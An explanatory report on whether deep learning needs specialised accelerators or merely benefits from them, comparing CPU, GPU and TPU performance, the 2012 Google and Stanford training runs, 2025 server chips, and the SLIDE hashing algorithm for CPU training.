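# Are specialised AI chips necessary for deep learning or only convenient? Evidence from hardware comparisons and algorithmic efficiency

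## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, which are large arrangements of simple numerical units. A computer adjusts the connections between the units, example by example, until the network performs a task well. Chatbots, image recognisers and the Go program AlphaGo were all built with it. Nearly all advanced networks are trained and run on accelerators, chips that perform many similar arithmetic operations at once. These are mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The CPU, the general-purpose processor in a laptop or office server, can do the same arithmetic, but usually much more slowly.

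In *Compute governance*, a LessWrong forum post dated 26 March 2022, Jan Hendrik Kirchner asked how much that difference matters. He wrote that most cutting-edge AI research ran on AI-specialised chips, but "it is unclear whether this is necessary or merely convenient". The alternative he considered was "commodity hardware", the ordinary CPUs that anyone can buy. He raised the question because of SLIDE, a program that trains neural networks on CPUs and had trained them faster than a GPU in its inventors' tests.

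The question matters to policymakers because many of their plans for AI depend on the chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply them, anyone can measure their computing power, and a few firms dominate key steps of their manufacture, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. US export controls aim to limit the ability of China and Macau to buy or produce certain advanced chips that AI developers can use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*. If ordinary processors worked as well, such controls would be much less effective. Kirchner pointed out that CPUs have a far larger second-hand market than AI chips, and that Intel and AMD lead CPU design while Nvidia and AMD lead AI chip design.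 The question also matters to forecasters, because their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive depend partly on the price of computation. Kirchner estimated that a sevenfold speed-up of training would bring those dates forward by at least six or seven years.

### Training, inference and the arithmetic inside them

A network's parameters are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and a large language model has billions of them. Training determines their values. The network processes a batch of data, software measures the error in its output, and a procedure called backpropagation works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. This cycle repeats, often hundreds of thousands of times. Inference means running the trained network on new inputs with the parameters fixed, as when a chatbot answers a question. Language models read and write text as tokens, which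 are words or pieces of words.

Training and inference both consist mostly of matrix multiplication. A layer of the network multiplies a list of numbers by its parameters and adds up the products; doing this for many tokens together means multiplying two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying one 1,000 × 1,000 table by another takes a billion multiplications and about as many additions, yet the two tables hold only two million numbers. Doubling the side of each table increases the arithmetic eightfold but the data only fourfold. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of a 2025 textbook from Google DeepMind, gives this as a large part of the reason engineers use designs dominated by matrix multiplication. As the matrices grow, a chip spends a smaller share of its time fetching numbers and a larger share calculating. Because each entry of the result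 is independent of the others, thousands of circuits can work on them simultaneously.

The unit for this work is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which Our World in Data (2025) defines as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers (the format in which computers store numbers with fractions). Counting FLOP for a transformer, the design behind most current language models, is easy. In the forward direction, each parameter multiplies one number and the product joins a sum, so a token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Inference stops there. Training also has to go backwards, and for every matrix multiplication in the forward pass the backward pass needs two of the same size: one finds how the error depends on the parameters, the other how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before needs in its turn. That adds 4 FLOP, and the total gives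 the standard rule for training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Writing a 1,000-token answer with it afterwards takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP, some sixty million times less.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer compares tokens. By the textbook's calculation, attention takes more computation than the rest of the model only when a text is longer than about eight times the model's internal width, or roughly 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. The rule also needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, counts only the parameters in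 use.

### CPUs, GPUs, TPUs and matrix engines

FLOP measure the size of a job. A machine's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. The types of chip differ mostly in how they reach high speeds.

A CPU is flexible but relatively slow at arithmetic. It can run a word processor, a bank's transactions or a neural network, and it copes well with programs full of branches and steps that depend on earlier steps. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* gives a simplified account in which a CPU repeatedly fetches values from memory, calculates, and stores the result, so its arithmetic circuits often wait for the slower memory. Real CPUs reduce this problem with small, fast memories and with vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. A GPU, originally designed for graphics, contains thousands of arithmetic units, typically 2,500 to 5,000 by Google's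 count. Google puts the gain over a CPU in a typical training job at about an order of magnitude. A TPU is so specialised for matrix multiplication that it cannot run a word processor. Its core is a grid of multiply-and-add circuits, 128 × 128 in older versions and 256 × 256 in recent ones. Each circuit passes its result directly to the next, so no number has to return to memory in the middle of a matrix multiplication.

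The TPU's grid is a matrix engine, a circuit that multiplies small blocks of numbers in one instruction. GPUs have had matrix engines since Nvidia's Volta generation, and these now supply most of a GPU's peak speed. *How to Think About GPUs* lists a peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s for the matrix engines in Nvidia's H100 and 66 trillion for its ordinary cores.

CPUs have matrix units too. Intel announced its version, AMX, in 2020 and first shipped it in 2023, according to *The Cambrian Explosion of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication for Quantized Deep Learning Inference* (2025). *A Flexible Instruction Set Architecture for Efficient GEMMs* (de Limas Santana, Armejach Sanosa and colleagues, 2025) found that on one core of an Intel server chip, AMX had 16 times the peak speed of vector instructions but was only 5.7 to 10 times faster in practice, partly because its fixed block sizes are a poor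 fit for the tall, thin matrices of real networks. Arm's equivalent, SME, is in Apple's M4 chips and in recent phone processors from MediaTek and Qualcomm. Chen and Chen (2026), in *SMEPilot*, measured 2.92 trillion FLOP/s from two workers on SME units and 1.85 trillion from eight on ordinary cores. Running both together gave 4.27 trillion, nearly the sum, but no extra memory bandwidth, because the two share one path to memory.

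This blurs the line between general-purpose and specialised hardware. Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that there is no completely agreed definition of an AI chip. A network trained "on a CPU" in 2026 may use circuits designed with neural networks in mind, so its success would be evidence against the need for separate accelerators, but not against the need for matrix engines.

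No chip sustains its peak speed in real work. Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that a job achieves. Epoch AI estimates it at around 30–50% for large training runs, with the rest lost to waiting for memory and for the network between chips. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 would train the small model above in about three and a half days. JAX's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, another chapter of the DeepMind textbook, gives the same calculation for Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would need about 44 days on 8,960 TPUs at 40% utilisation.

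### Four senses of "necessary"

Deep learning is possible without accelerators **in principle**, because matrix multiplication is ordinary arithmetic that any computer with enough memory and time can do. At the average speeds that de Limas Santana and colleagues measured, one CPU core would take about 33 years to train the small model with vector instructions, or about five years with its matrix engine.

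In a stronger, **practical** sense, specialised chips are necessary if no feasible amount of general-purpose hardware, money and time would give the same result. Whether they are depends on the scale of the training. A job that takes 33 years on one core would take four months on a hundred if the work divided perfectly among them, and a university could arrange that many cores. Training LLaMA 3 in the same 44 days as the TPUs would take about 2.2 million cores with matrix engines, or 14 million without, even ignoring the time that so many processors would lose exchanging results.

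Accelerators can also be necessary **economically**, when CPUs could do the same work but at many times the cost. CSET's *AI Chips* (2020) estimates that a developer who uses CPUs or outdated accelerators may pay "tens to thousands of times more" for the same application. How much this matters depends on the original cost. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). A thousand times that is $5,000, which a determined hobbyist could afford. CSET's figure for training a leading system was up to $100 million, and a thousand times that is $100 billion, a sum large enough to make the economic obstacle a practical one for almost everybody.

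In the **historical** sense, the question is whether researchers would have arrived at deep learning without such chips. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that hardware held it back for decades. Her title refers to the way an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, whatever its merits. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks (the classic design for images) by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were too inefficient at matrix multiplication to train networks with many layers. Most parallel computers of that period were better suited to logic programming. Deep networks became popular only after researchers in the 2000s began using GPUs made for video games.

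This is persuasive evidence of a delay, but weaker evidence that only accelerators could have ended it, since Hooker also describes a long shortage of suitable software and admits that the counterfactual is hard to model. She also reports that capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers. It suggests that developers may be committing further to them because the hardware suits them, at the expense of alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps. Some of today's dependence on accelerators may therefore exist because researchers kept the methods that accelerators run well.

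The need for an accelerator also depends on the task, even within a single model. When a language model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, and the large matrices keep many arithmetic circuits busy. When it writes, it usually produces one token at a time and must read through its parameters for each one while doing little arithmetic with them. Chen and Chen find that memory bandwidth limits this second phase, so moving the work to a matrix engine does not ease the main bottleneck. Arithmetic speed is therefore a much stronger argument for accelerators in training than in writing replies to a single user.

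### A fixed result and a moving frontier

The date complicates all these judgements, because the same result gets cheaper. The ImageNet classifier that cost over $1,000 in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues describe this process with two functions. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h represents the price performance of hardware. Those operations yield a model of performance p = f_a(b), where f_a represents the efficiency of algorithms. Both functions rise over time, which has two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The "performance effect" is that a given sum buys a better model each year, including for the richest developers. Unless performance has a ceiling, those developers stay ahead and reach new capabilities first.

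Falling costs mean that someone with only CPUs can eventually do a job for what it costs on accelerators today. Suppose a CPU system costs 32 times as much as an accelerator system for the same job, and better algorithms halve the necessary computation every year. After five halvings, the CPU user pays what the accelerator user pays now. (This assumes that the algorithms help both kinds of chip equally, which is not always so.) Meanwhile, the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, also advances. Epoch AI finds that the computation behind AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and at that pace it grows about 1,600-fold in five years. CPUs could therefore remain indefinitely able to do what the best systems did five years earlier, yet unable to build the current best systems.

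### The two positions

CSET's report argues that AI chips are necessary. It grants that CPUs can handle some simpler AI tasks, but holds that they become less useful as AI advances. According to CSET, AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs because they calculate in parallel, use low-precision numbers that need fewer transistors, and speed up access to memory. CSET equates a thousandfold advantage with 26 years of CPU improvement under Moore's Law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years; Kirchner's post gives about 20 years. CSET concludes that cost and speed make it "virtually impossible" to develop and deploy cutting-edge AI without state-of-the-art AI chips. By this it means current chips, since older accelerators also fall far behind on cost.

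The case that specialised chips are only convenient comes from the computer scientist Anshumali Shrivastava and his colleagues, who invented SLIDE. They observe that any one input activates only a small fraction of a network's units, but standard training does the arithmetic for all of them. An algorithm that could identify the active units in advance and skip the others would do far less work, and the irregular searching involved would suit a CPU. Shrivastava's company, ThirdAI, said in a statement quoted in *Compute governance* that its software "can achieve or even surpass GPU-level performance on commodity CPU hardware". Kirchner took the claim seriously enough to trace its consequences for policy, though he guessed that CPUs would probably not make a comeback. CSET compares chips doing the calculations that deep learning normally requires, while Shrivastava's group argues that most of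 those calculations are unnecessary.

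## One network on 16,000 CPU cores and on three GPU servers, 2012–2013

In 2012 and 2013, two teams that both included Andrew Ng of Stanford University trained nearly the same neural network, one on CPUs and the other on GPUs, and neither tried to skip any of the usual arithmetic. Their results therefore allow a fairly direct comparison of the hardware, although the chips were not the only difference.

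### Google's thousand machines

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabelled pictures. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from an internal description of it. The network had nine layers and 1 billion parameters, when other large networks had around 10 million. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. Afterwards, one unit in the network could tell faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, where answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%. Other units responded to cats and to human bodies. After further training on labelled photographs, this CPU-trained network sorted ImageNet pictures into some 22,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy,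 beating the previous best of 9.3%.

The work ran on DistBelief, Google's software for dividing training among many machines, which Dean, Corrado and colleagues describe in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*. DistBelief spread each copy of the network over 169 machines, which exchanged results wherever a connection crossed from one machine to another. This suited the autoencoder, because each unit connected only to a small patch of the layer below. DistBelief also ran five copies at once on different portions of the images. For each batch of 100 images, a copy fetched the current parameters from a shared store, calculated how they should change, and sent the changes back without waiting for the other copies, so the copies often worked from slightly outdated parameters. Dean and colleagues had little theory to suggest that this was safe, but it worked well in practice.

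Google had two reasons to use CPUs. The first was that GPUs of the time typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory, and Dean and colleagues note that they gave little speed-up when a model did not fit. A billion parameters at four bytes each fill 4 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. The second reason was that Google already had the CPUs. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's engineers had discussed buying specialised hardware since 2006, but had decided that spare capacity in its data centres could run the few suitable programs "virtually for free".

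With enough machines, CPUs could even train a network faster than a GPU. Dean and colleagues used them to train a speech-recognition network of 42 million parameters to the same accuracy in less than a tenth of the time that one GPU needed. Their stated aim was the shortest training time, whatever resources it took, and their fastest set-up ran 200 copies of the network at once. Splitting a single copy across machines was also inefficient. An image network of 1.7 billion parameters ran just over 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one, so each machine contributed about 15% of what it could have done alone. A single copy of the speech network ran fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one, and adding more slowed it down.

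### Stanford's three servers

Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, rebuilt the experiment with hardware that a university could buy. ("COTS" stands for "commodity off-the-shelf", which here refers to gaming GPUs rather than the CPUs in Kirchner's post.) Twelve Nvidia GTX 680 GPUs, four in each of three servers, could train a network of Google's size in a couple of days. Their version had 1.8 billion parameters and closely followed Google's design. Its best units scored 88.2% on faces, 80.2% on bodies and 73.0% on cats, against 81.7%, 76.7% and 74.8% for Google's. The test pictures differed slightly, but the results are clearly similar.

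The GPUs also needed a fast connection between servers. A GPU could compute the parameter changes for an image in milliseconds, but copying 1 gigabyte of parameters to another server over ordinary Ethernet took at least eight seconds. The team therefore bought InfiniBand, a much faster network normally found in supercomputers. They also gave each GPU its own region of every image, so that most of the data the GPUs exchanged came from the borders between regions.

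The calculations were also slow at first. Their first program reached only 300 billion FLOP/s on GPUs capable of more than a trillion, because a network in which every unit takes input from a different patch does not produce the large, dense matrices that GPUs multiply well. They changed the network so that blocks of units shared the same patch, which turned the work into many dense multiplications, and the main calculations then ran at 700 to 890 billion FLOP/s. This is a small, well-documented example of researchers adapting the model to the chip, as Hooker describes.

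With all 16 of their servers, Coates and colleagues could train a network of 11.2 billion parameters in about three days. Its best units recognised faces, bodies and cats less well than those of the smaller network. By then, the hardware could train larger networks than anyone knew how to use for this task.

AlexNet, the network that did most to persuade researchers to adopt deep learning, needed far less hardware. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it at the University of Toronto in 2012 in five to six days, using two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. It won that year's ImageNet competition by a wide margin. AlexNet had only 60 million parameters, largely because it was convolutional, which means it applied the same small set of parameters at every position in the image. Google's autoencoder had separate parameters for each position, so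 comparing the two networks by parameter count exaggerates how much their arithmetic differed.

| Network | Hardware | Parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's autoencoder | 1,000 machines, 16,000 CPU cores | 1 billion | 3 days |
| Stanford's version | 3 servers, 12 GPUs | 1.8 billion | a couple of days |
| Stanford's largest network | 16 servers, 64 GPUs | 11.2 billion | about 3 days |
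| AlexNet | 1 machine, 2 GPUs | 60 million | 5–6 days |

Neither team published its costs. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) presented the Stanford system as a way for "cash-strapped companies and institutions" to do such research. At the GTX 680's launch price of $499, the twelve GPUs would have cost about $6,000, not counting the servers and InfiniBand equipment. A thousand servers would have cost many times more, though Google already owned them and could use them for other work after the three-day run.

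### What the ratio contains

Google used 48,000 core-days and Stanford about 24 GPU-days, so one GPU did the work of about 2,000 CPU cores. That ratio reflects differences between the two systems as much as between the chips. In tests described below, one core of a good 2009 desktop CPU multiplied matrices at about 23 billion FLOP/s, and Coates and colleagues measured 1,080 billion for a GTX 680. At those speeds, one GPU matched about 46 cores, which leaves a factor of more than 40 that matrix multiplication speed doesn't explain.

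Much of the gap comes from dividing the work among machines. Dean and colleagues measured a nearly sevenfold loss of efficiency on 81 machines, and Google spread each copy of the network over twice as many. Le and colleagues also assigned some of the 16,000 cores to reading data or sending results, so those cores did no arithmetic. The training methods differed too, since Google trained all the layers together and Stanford trained them one after another. Three servers on a fast network avoid most of the coordination overhead of a thousand on a slow one. This is a real but indirect advantage of GPUs, which fit more arithmetic into each server and so reduce the number of servers needed. A CPU cluster with better networking would have gained part of the same advantage.

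### Why a GPU multiplies matrices faster

The direct advantage comes from how the designers used their transistors. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) compared an Intel Core i7-960 with an Nvidia GTX 280, both typical of the years just before these experiments. The CPU had four cores at 3.2 GHz, each able to apply an instruction to four numbers at once, so it could process 16 numbers at a time. The GPU had 240 simple arithmetic units at 1.3 GHz, so it could process 15 times as many numbers at once with only twice as many transistors.

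The CPU's transistors went largely into finishing a single task quickly. Its circuits predict which way a program will branch, reorder instructions to reduce waiting, and keep recently used data in large caches. A GPU multiplying matrices needs less of this circuitry because the branches are predictable and, when one thread (an independent stream of work) is waiting for memory, the GPU can switch to one of hundreds of others. Google's first TPU went furthest in reducing such circuitry, with Jouppi and colleagues reporting that control circuits occupied just 2% of the chip.

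Arithmetic units are useful only if data reaches them in time. Consider multiplying two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, each number taking four bytes. Every one of the 16.8 million entries in the result requires 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole job takes

2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion FLOP.

Lee and colleagues measured matrix multiplication at 94 billion FLOP/s on the CPU and 364 billion on the GPU. At those speeds, the computation would take 1.5 seconds on the CPU and 0.38 seconds on the GPU.

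If the chip fetched both numbers from main memory for every multiplication, it would move 8 × 4,096³ bytes, or about 550 gigabytes. The CPU's memory could deliver at most 32 gigabytes a second and the GPU's 141. Fetching would therefore take 17 seconds on the CPU and 3.9 on the GPU, ten times longer than the arithmetic. Programmers avoid this by cutting the matrices into tiles. A chip loads a 32 × 32 tile from each matrix into its fast internal memory and uses every number 32 times before discarding it. The two tiles together take up 8 kilobytes. The traffic falls 32-fold to 17 gigabytes, which takes 0.54 seconds on the CPU and 0.12 on the GPU. The arithmetic is now the slower part on both chips, so adding arithmetic units speeds up the calculation. Larger tiles reduce the traffic further, down to a minimum of 0.2 gigabytes if each matrix crosses the memory connection once.

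If the second matrix has only one column, as when a network handles one input at a time, the chip must still read all 67 megabytes of the first matrix, but it uses each number only once, for a total of 34 million FLOP. Reading takes 2.1 milliseconds on the CPU and 0.5 on the GPU, several times longer than the calculation, and tiles cannot help because there is nothing to reuse. The GPU is still about four times faster, but now only because its memory is faster.

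Stanford's result did not depend on low-precision numbers, since the GPUs used the same 32-bit format as most scientific software of the day. Low-precision numbers became important soon afterwards, because neural networks tolerate small rounding errors and shorter numbers need less energy and chip area. Jouppi and colleagues report that multiplying two 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and area of multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers, and that the saving for addition is 13-fold in energy and 38-fold in area. The first TPU therefore had room for 65,536 multiply-and-add circuits, while a GPU chip of its generation had 2,496 for 32-bit numbers. Shorter numbers also reduce the amount of data that has to be moved.

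### Measurements from 2.5 to a thousandfold

Published estimates of how much faster GPUs are than CPUs differ by a factor of several hundred. Lee and colleagues found one of the smallest differences. They ran 14 highly parallel programs on the Core i7 CPU and the GTX 280 GPU, with code tuned for both, and the GPU was on average 2.5 times as fast. It was 3.9 times as fast at matrix multiplication and almost 15 times as fast at detecting collisions between objects, where it could use its special graphics circuits, but it was slower than the CPU at sorting. Earlier papers had reported speedups of 10 to 1,000 times. Lee and colleagues attribute these larger figures to comparisons of carefully tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code and, in some cases, of a powerful GPU with a laptop processor.

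They all worked for Intel, which had an obvious interest in finding a small GPU speedup. But their comparison favoured the GPU by leaving out the time needed to move data to it, and the speedups they found are close to the ratios of the chips' peak speeds and memory bandwidths. The result is credible for chips of that time but does not apply to later ones, because neither chip tested had a matrix engine.

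Seven years later, Google's TPU paper reported much larger speedups for a different task, running networks that were already trained. Jouppi and colleagues ran six of Google's own networks on the TPU, an 18-core Intel Haswell server CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU. The TPU was on average 14.5 times as fast as the CPU when the six networks counted equally, and 29 times as fast when weighted by how much Google used each one. The individual results ranged from 1.2 to 71 times, and the calculation above explains most of the spread. The TPU needed about 1,350 operations per byte of parameters read to keep its circuits busy. The image networks mostly came close to that or exceeded it, and they ran 40 and 71 times as fast as on the CPU. The two recurrent networks (a design for sequences such as speech and text) performed fewer than 100 operations per byte, so the TPU spent most of its time waiting for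 memory and was 1.2 and 3.5 times as fast.

GPUs had made an enormous difference to Stanford's training runs, but here the K80 was only 1.1 times as fast as the CPU, averaged equally across the networks. One of the networks had to respond within 7 milliseconds because users were waiting, so neither chip could gather enough requests into a batch to work efficiently. Under that limit, the CPU and the GPU ran at about 40% of their best rate and the TPU at 80%.

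Because Google would not disclose what it paid for chips, Jouppi and colleagues used energy as a stand-in for cost. Per watt, the TPU did 41 to 83 times as much work as the CPU excluding the server that housed it, and 17 to 34 times as much including the server. Software also affects this comparison, because the TPU used 8-bit integers while the CPU ran its usual floating-point code. One network ran about 3.5 times as fast on the CPU when engineers rewrote it to use 8-bit integers. Jouppi and colleagues acknowledge that a similar gain on all six networks would reduce the TPU's advantage from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

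CSET gives the widest range, tens to thousands of times, which covers training and inference and every kind of chip from GPUs to custom single-purpose designs. CSET chose a thousandfold improvement as the example for its conversion into years. *Compute governance* repeats this figure as "up to a thousand times", although CSET did not present it as a ceiling or a typical value. A thousandfold improvement is almost exactly ten doublings. Kirchner arrives at 20 years by allowing the traditional two years for each doubling, while CSET's 26 years implies 2.6, which fits its argument that Moore's Law is slowing down.

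These measurements suggest that, up to about 2015, accelerators outperformed CPUs of the same generation by roughly 3 to 30 times when both ran well-written code. Larger gaps usually involve poor CPU code, networks that suit the accelerator unusually well, or low-precision circuits that the CPU lacked.

### Server chips in 2025

CPUs and GPUs have both changed since then, and the answer now depends mainly on whether the CPU has a matrix engine. The table compares Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, a top server CPU in 2025, with Nvidia's B200, a leading GPU of the same year. The B200's price of $35,000 is an assumption, based on the middle of the range that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave for its generation in 2024. The CPU's price is Intel's list price after a cut in early 2025.

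| | Xeon, vector instructions | Xeon, matrix engines | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 16 | 262 | 2,250 |
| Power (watts) | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Price | $12,460 | $12,460 | about $35,000 |
| Billion FLOP/s per watt | 33 | 520 | 2,250 |
| Billion FLOP/s per dollar | 1.3 | 21 | 64 |

The CPU speeds are calculated from its base clock of 2 GHz. The vector figure is for 32-bit numbers, and the other two are for the 16-bit numbers common in training. Without its matrix engines, the CPU is about 140 times slower than the GPU, 70 times slower per watt and 50 times slower per dollar. Using them reduces these gaps to factors of about 9, 4 and 3.

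These are peak speeds for single chips, and comparing them favours the CPU. De Limas Santana and colleagues found that Intel's matrix engine falls well short of its peak in practice. The B200 can also read its memory at 8 terabytes a second, nearly ten times the CPU's best rate, and can double its speed with 8-bit numbers or quadruple it with 4-bit numbers. But a GPU needs a server with a CPU in it, which the table does not count. A fair estimate for 16-bit training on one machine would be somewhat above the ratios for the matrix engines and well below CSET's ratios in the thousands.

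Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips also rose about 49% a year between early 2023 and late 2025, though nearly all of that gain came after the middle of 2024. A CPU whose performance per dollar doubled every two years, as under the traditional Moore's Law, would improve by 41% a year and fall behind AI chips only slowly. The CPU's position changed more in a single step, when Intel added the matrix engine.

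### Who could afford to use CPUs

Google trained its network on CPUs, so accelerators were not necessary in 2012 even for a frontier result, but most people who wanted to produce such a result needed them. Coates and colleagues point out that most deep-learning researchers probably could not get access to 16,000 cores but could get three servers with gaming cards. Google could treat its CPUs as free because it had bought them for other purposes and used them to train the network for three days.

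CPUs had been the cheapest choice for one experiment, but they became too expensive once Google wanted to use neural networks in its products. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the company projected in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition alone would require its data centres to double in size, which would be very expensive with ordinary CPUs. Google bought GPUs for training, and designed, built and installed the first TPU for inference in 15 months.

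The training run was tiny by later standards. Twelve GPUs working at 0.8 trillion FLOP/s for two days perform about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a seventieth of what the billion-parameter language model in the earlier example needs and less than a three-millionth of what LLaMA 3 needs. A run that small was feasible on Google's CPUs even though coordination wasted most of their capacity. Whether a CPU system can train a model that needs thousands or millions of times more computation depends on how much of that waste better networks and built-in matrix engines can remove, and on whether all of the arithmetic is needed.

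## SLIDE, a CPU algorithm that outran a GPU

Anshumali Shrivastava's group at Rice University worked with Intel engineers to test how much of the arithmetic a network needs. In *SLIDE*, Chen, Medini and colleagues (2019) described a program, the Sub-LInear Deep learning Engine, that trained a network of about 100 million parameters on 44 CPU cores. It was up to 3.5 times faster than standard software on an Nvidia V100, a leading data-centre GPU of the time, because it skipped more than 99% of the calculations in the network's largest layer.

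The tests used networks that choose among a huge number of labels. In Amazon-670K, the network takes a description of a product and predicts which of 670,091 other products a buyer might also want. Delicious-200K contains bookmarks from the website del.icio.us and has 205,443 possible labels. Each network had a single hidden layer of 128 units and an output layer with one unit for every label. An Amazon product has only about 75 non-zero features, so the hidden layer takes about 75 × 128 = 9,600 multiplications. The output layer takes 128 × 670,091, or about 86 million, and nearly all of them are used to score products that the network will not recommend.

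### Finding the active units by hashing

An output unit calculates its score by multiplying each of its 128 weights by the corresponding number from the hidden layer and adding the products. If we treat the weights and the hidden-layer numbers as two arrows in 128-dimensional space, the score tends to be high when the arrows point in similar directions. SLIDE needs to find the units whose arrows point in a similar direction to the hidden layer's, without checking every unit.

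It does this with locality-sensitive hashing. A hash function turns a piece of data into a short code, which can serve as the address of a storage bucket. Ordinary hash functions scatter similar items at random, while a locality-sensitive one tends to put them in the same bucket. For Delicious-200K, Chen and colleagues used a version called Simhash. It takes a random pattern of +1s, 0s and −1s, adds or subtracts the entries of the list accordingly, and keeps only the sign of the total, which gives one bit. Two arrows at an angle of θ degrees get the same bit with probability

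p = 1 − θ/180.

Nine such bits form an address, so there are 2⁹ = 512 buckets. All nine bits agree with probability p⁹, which is 19% for arrows 30° apart, 2.6% at 60° and 0.2% at 90°. A unit 30° from the input is therefore about 100 times as likely to share its bucket as a unit at 90°. SLIDE keeps 50 of these tables, each with its own random patterns, so a unit missed in one table may be found in another.

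Training then works as follows:

1. Before training, SLIDE hashes the weights of every output unit and stores the unit's number in the matching bucket of each table.
2. For each training example, it calculates the hidden layer in the usual way, hashes the result and looks in the matching buckets. It goes through the tables in random order until it has found enough units, which it treats as active.
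3. It calculates scores for the active units only and counts the rest as zero.
4. It sends the error back through the active units and changes only their weights.
5. Changed weights belong at new addresses, so SLIDE rehashes the units from time to time. It does so first after 50 batches and then at growing intervals, because weights change most at the start.

SLIDE runs each example in a batch in its own thread, and the threads update the shared weights directly without waiting for one another. Google's DistBelief also allowed uncoordinated updates. They do little harm in SLIDE because two examples seldom activate the same units. With 32 cores, SLIDE kept them busy 85% of the time, compared with 32% for TensorFlow, Google's deep-learning software.

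### Counting the operations

The output layer for Delicious-200K has 128 × 205,443 = 26.3 million weights. A dense calculation takes 158 million FLOP per training example, using the usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight.

SLIDE activates about 1,000 of the units, which have 128,000 weights in total. Processing these weights takes 768,000 FLOP. SLIDE also computes 9 × 50 = 450 bits to hash the input. This takes about 19,000 additions if each pattern uses a third of the 128 entries, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

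SLIDE also has to update its tables. Rehashing all 205,443 units takes about 4 billion additions, or roughly 600,000 per example when spread over the first 50 batches of 128 examples. That is nearly as much as the useful work, and it brings SLIDE's total at the start of training to about 1.4 million operations per example, around 110 times fewer than the dense calculation. As rehashing becomes less frequent, the saving approaches 200-fold.

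Chen and colleagues also point out that if only 1% of the units are active in each of two neighbouring layers, only 0.01% of the weights between them matter. They did not test this larger potential saving, because they hashed only the output layer in their experiments.

SLIDE cut the number of operations a hundredfold, but training sped up by less than that because the remaining operations access memory in an unpredictable order. Profiling showed that waiting for memory was SLIDE's largest inefficiency.

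### The race against a V100

Chen and colleagues ran SLIDE and TensorFlow on one server with two 22-core Intel Xeon processors and a 32-gigabyte V100 GPU. On Amazon-670K, SLIDE trained in about 2 hours on the CPUs, while TensorFlow took 5.5 hours on the GPU, 2.7 times as long. On Delicious-200K, SLIDE was 1.8 times as fast as TensorFlow on the GPU. Better use of memory and vector instructions then sped SLIDE up by about 1.3 times, which raised its advantage on Amazon-670K to the headline figure of 3.5 times. The paper's abstract gives the times as 1 hour and 3.5 hours, which do not fit the earlier pair because tuning SLIDE could not have made the GPU faster. The tuned SLIDE was also over ten times as fast as TensorFlow on the same CPUs.

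Although it skipped so many units, SLIDE was as accurate as the dense network after any given number of batches. But the choice of units mattered. Chen and colleagues also tried sampled softmax, a common shortcut that scores a random selection of labels. Sampled softmax needed about 20% of the labels to reach a decent accuracy and still levelled off below SLIDE, which used about 0.5%.

Two years later, Daghaghi, Meisburger and colleagues rewrote the program for two newer Intel servers, with 48 and 112 cores (*Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs*, 2021). They added vector instructions that handle 16 numbers at once and, on the larger server, 16-bit arithmetic. Together these made SLIDE about 1.7 times faster, but most of the overall improvement came from rearranging memory. The original program scattered its data. The new one stored the examples in a batch side by side, and likewise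 the weights in a layer, so a fetch by one thread often brought in numbers that another thread was about to need.

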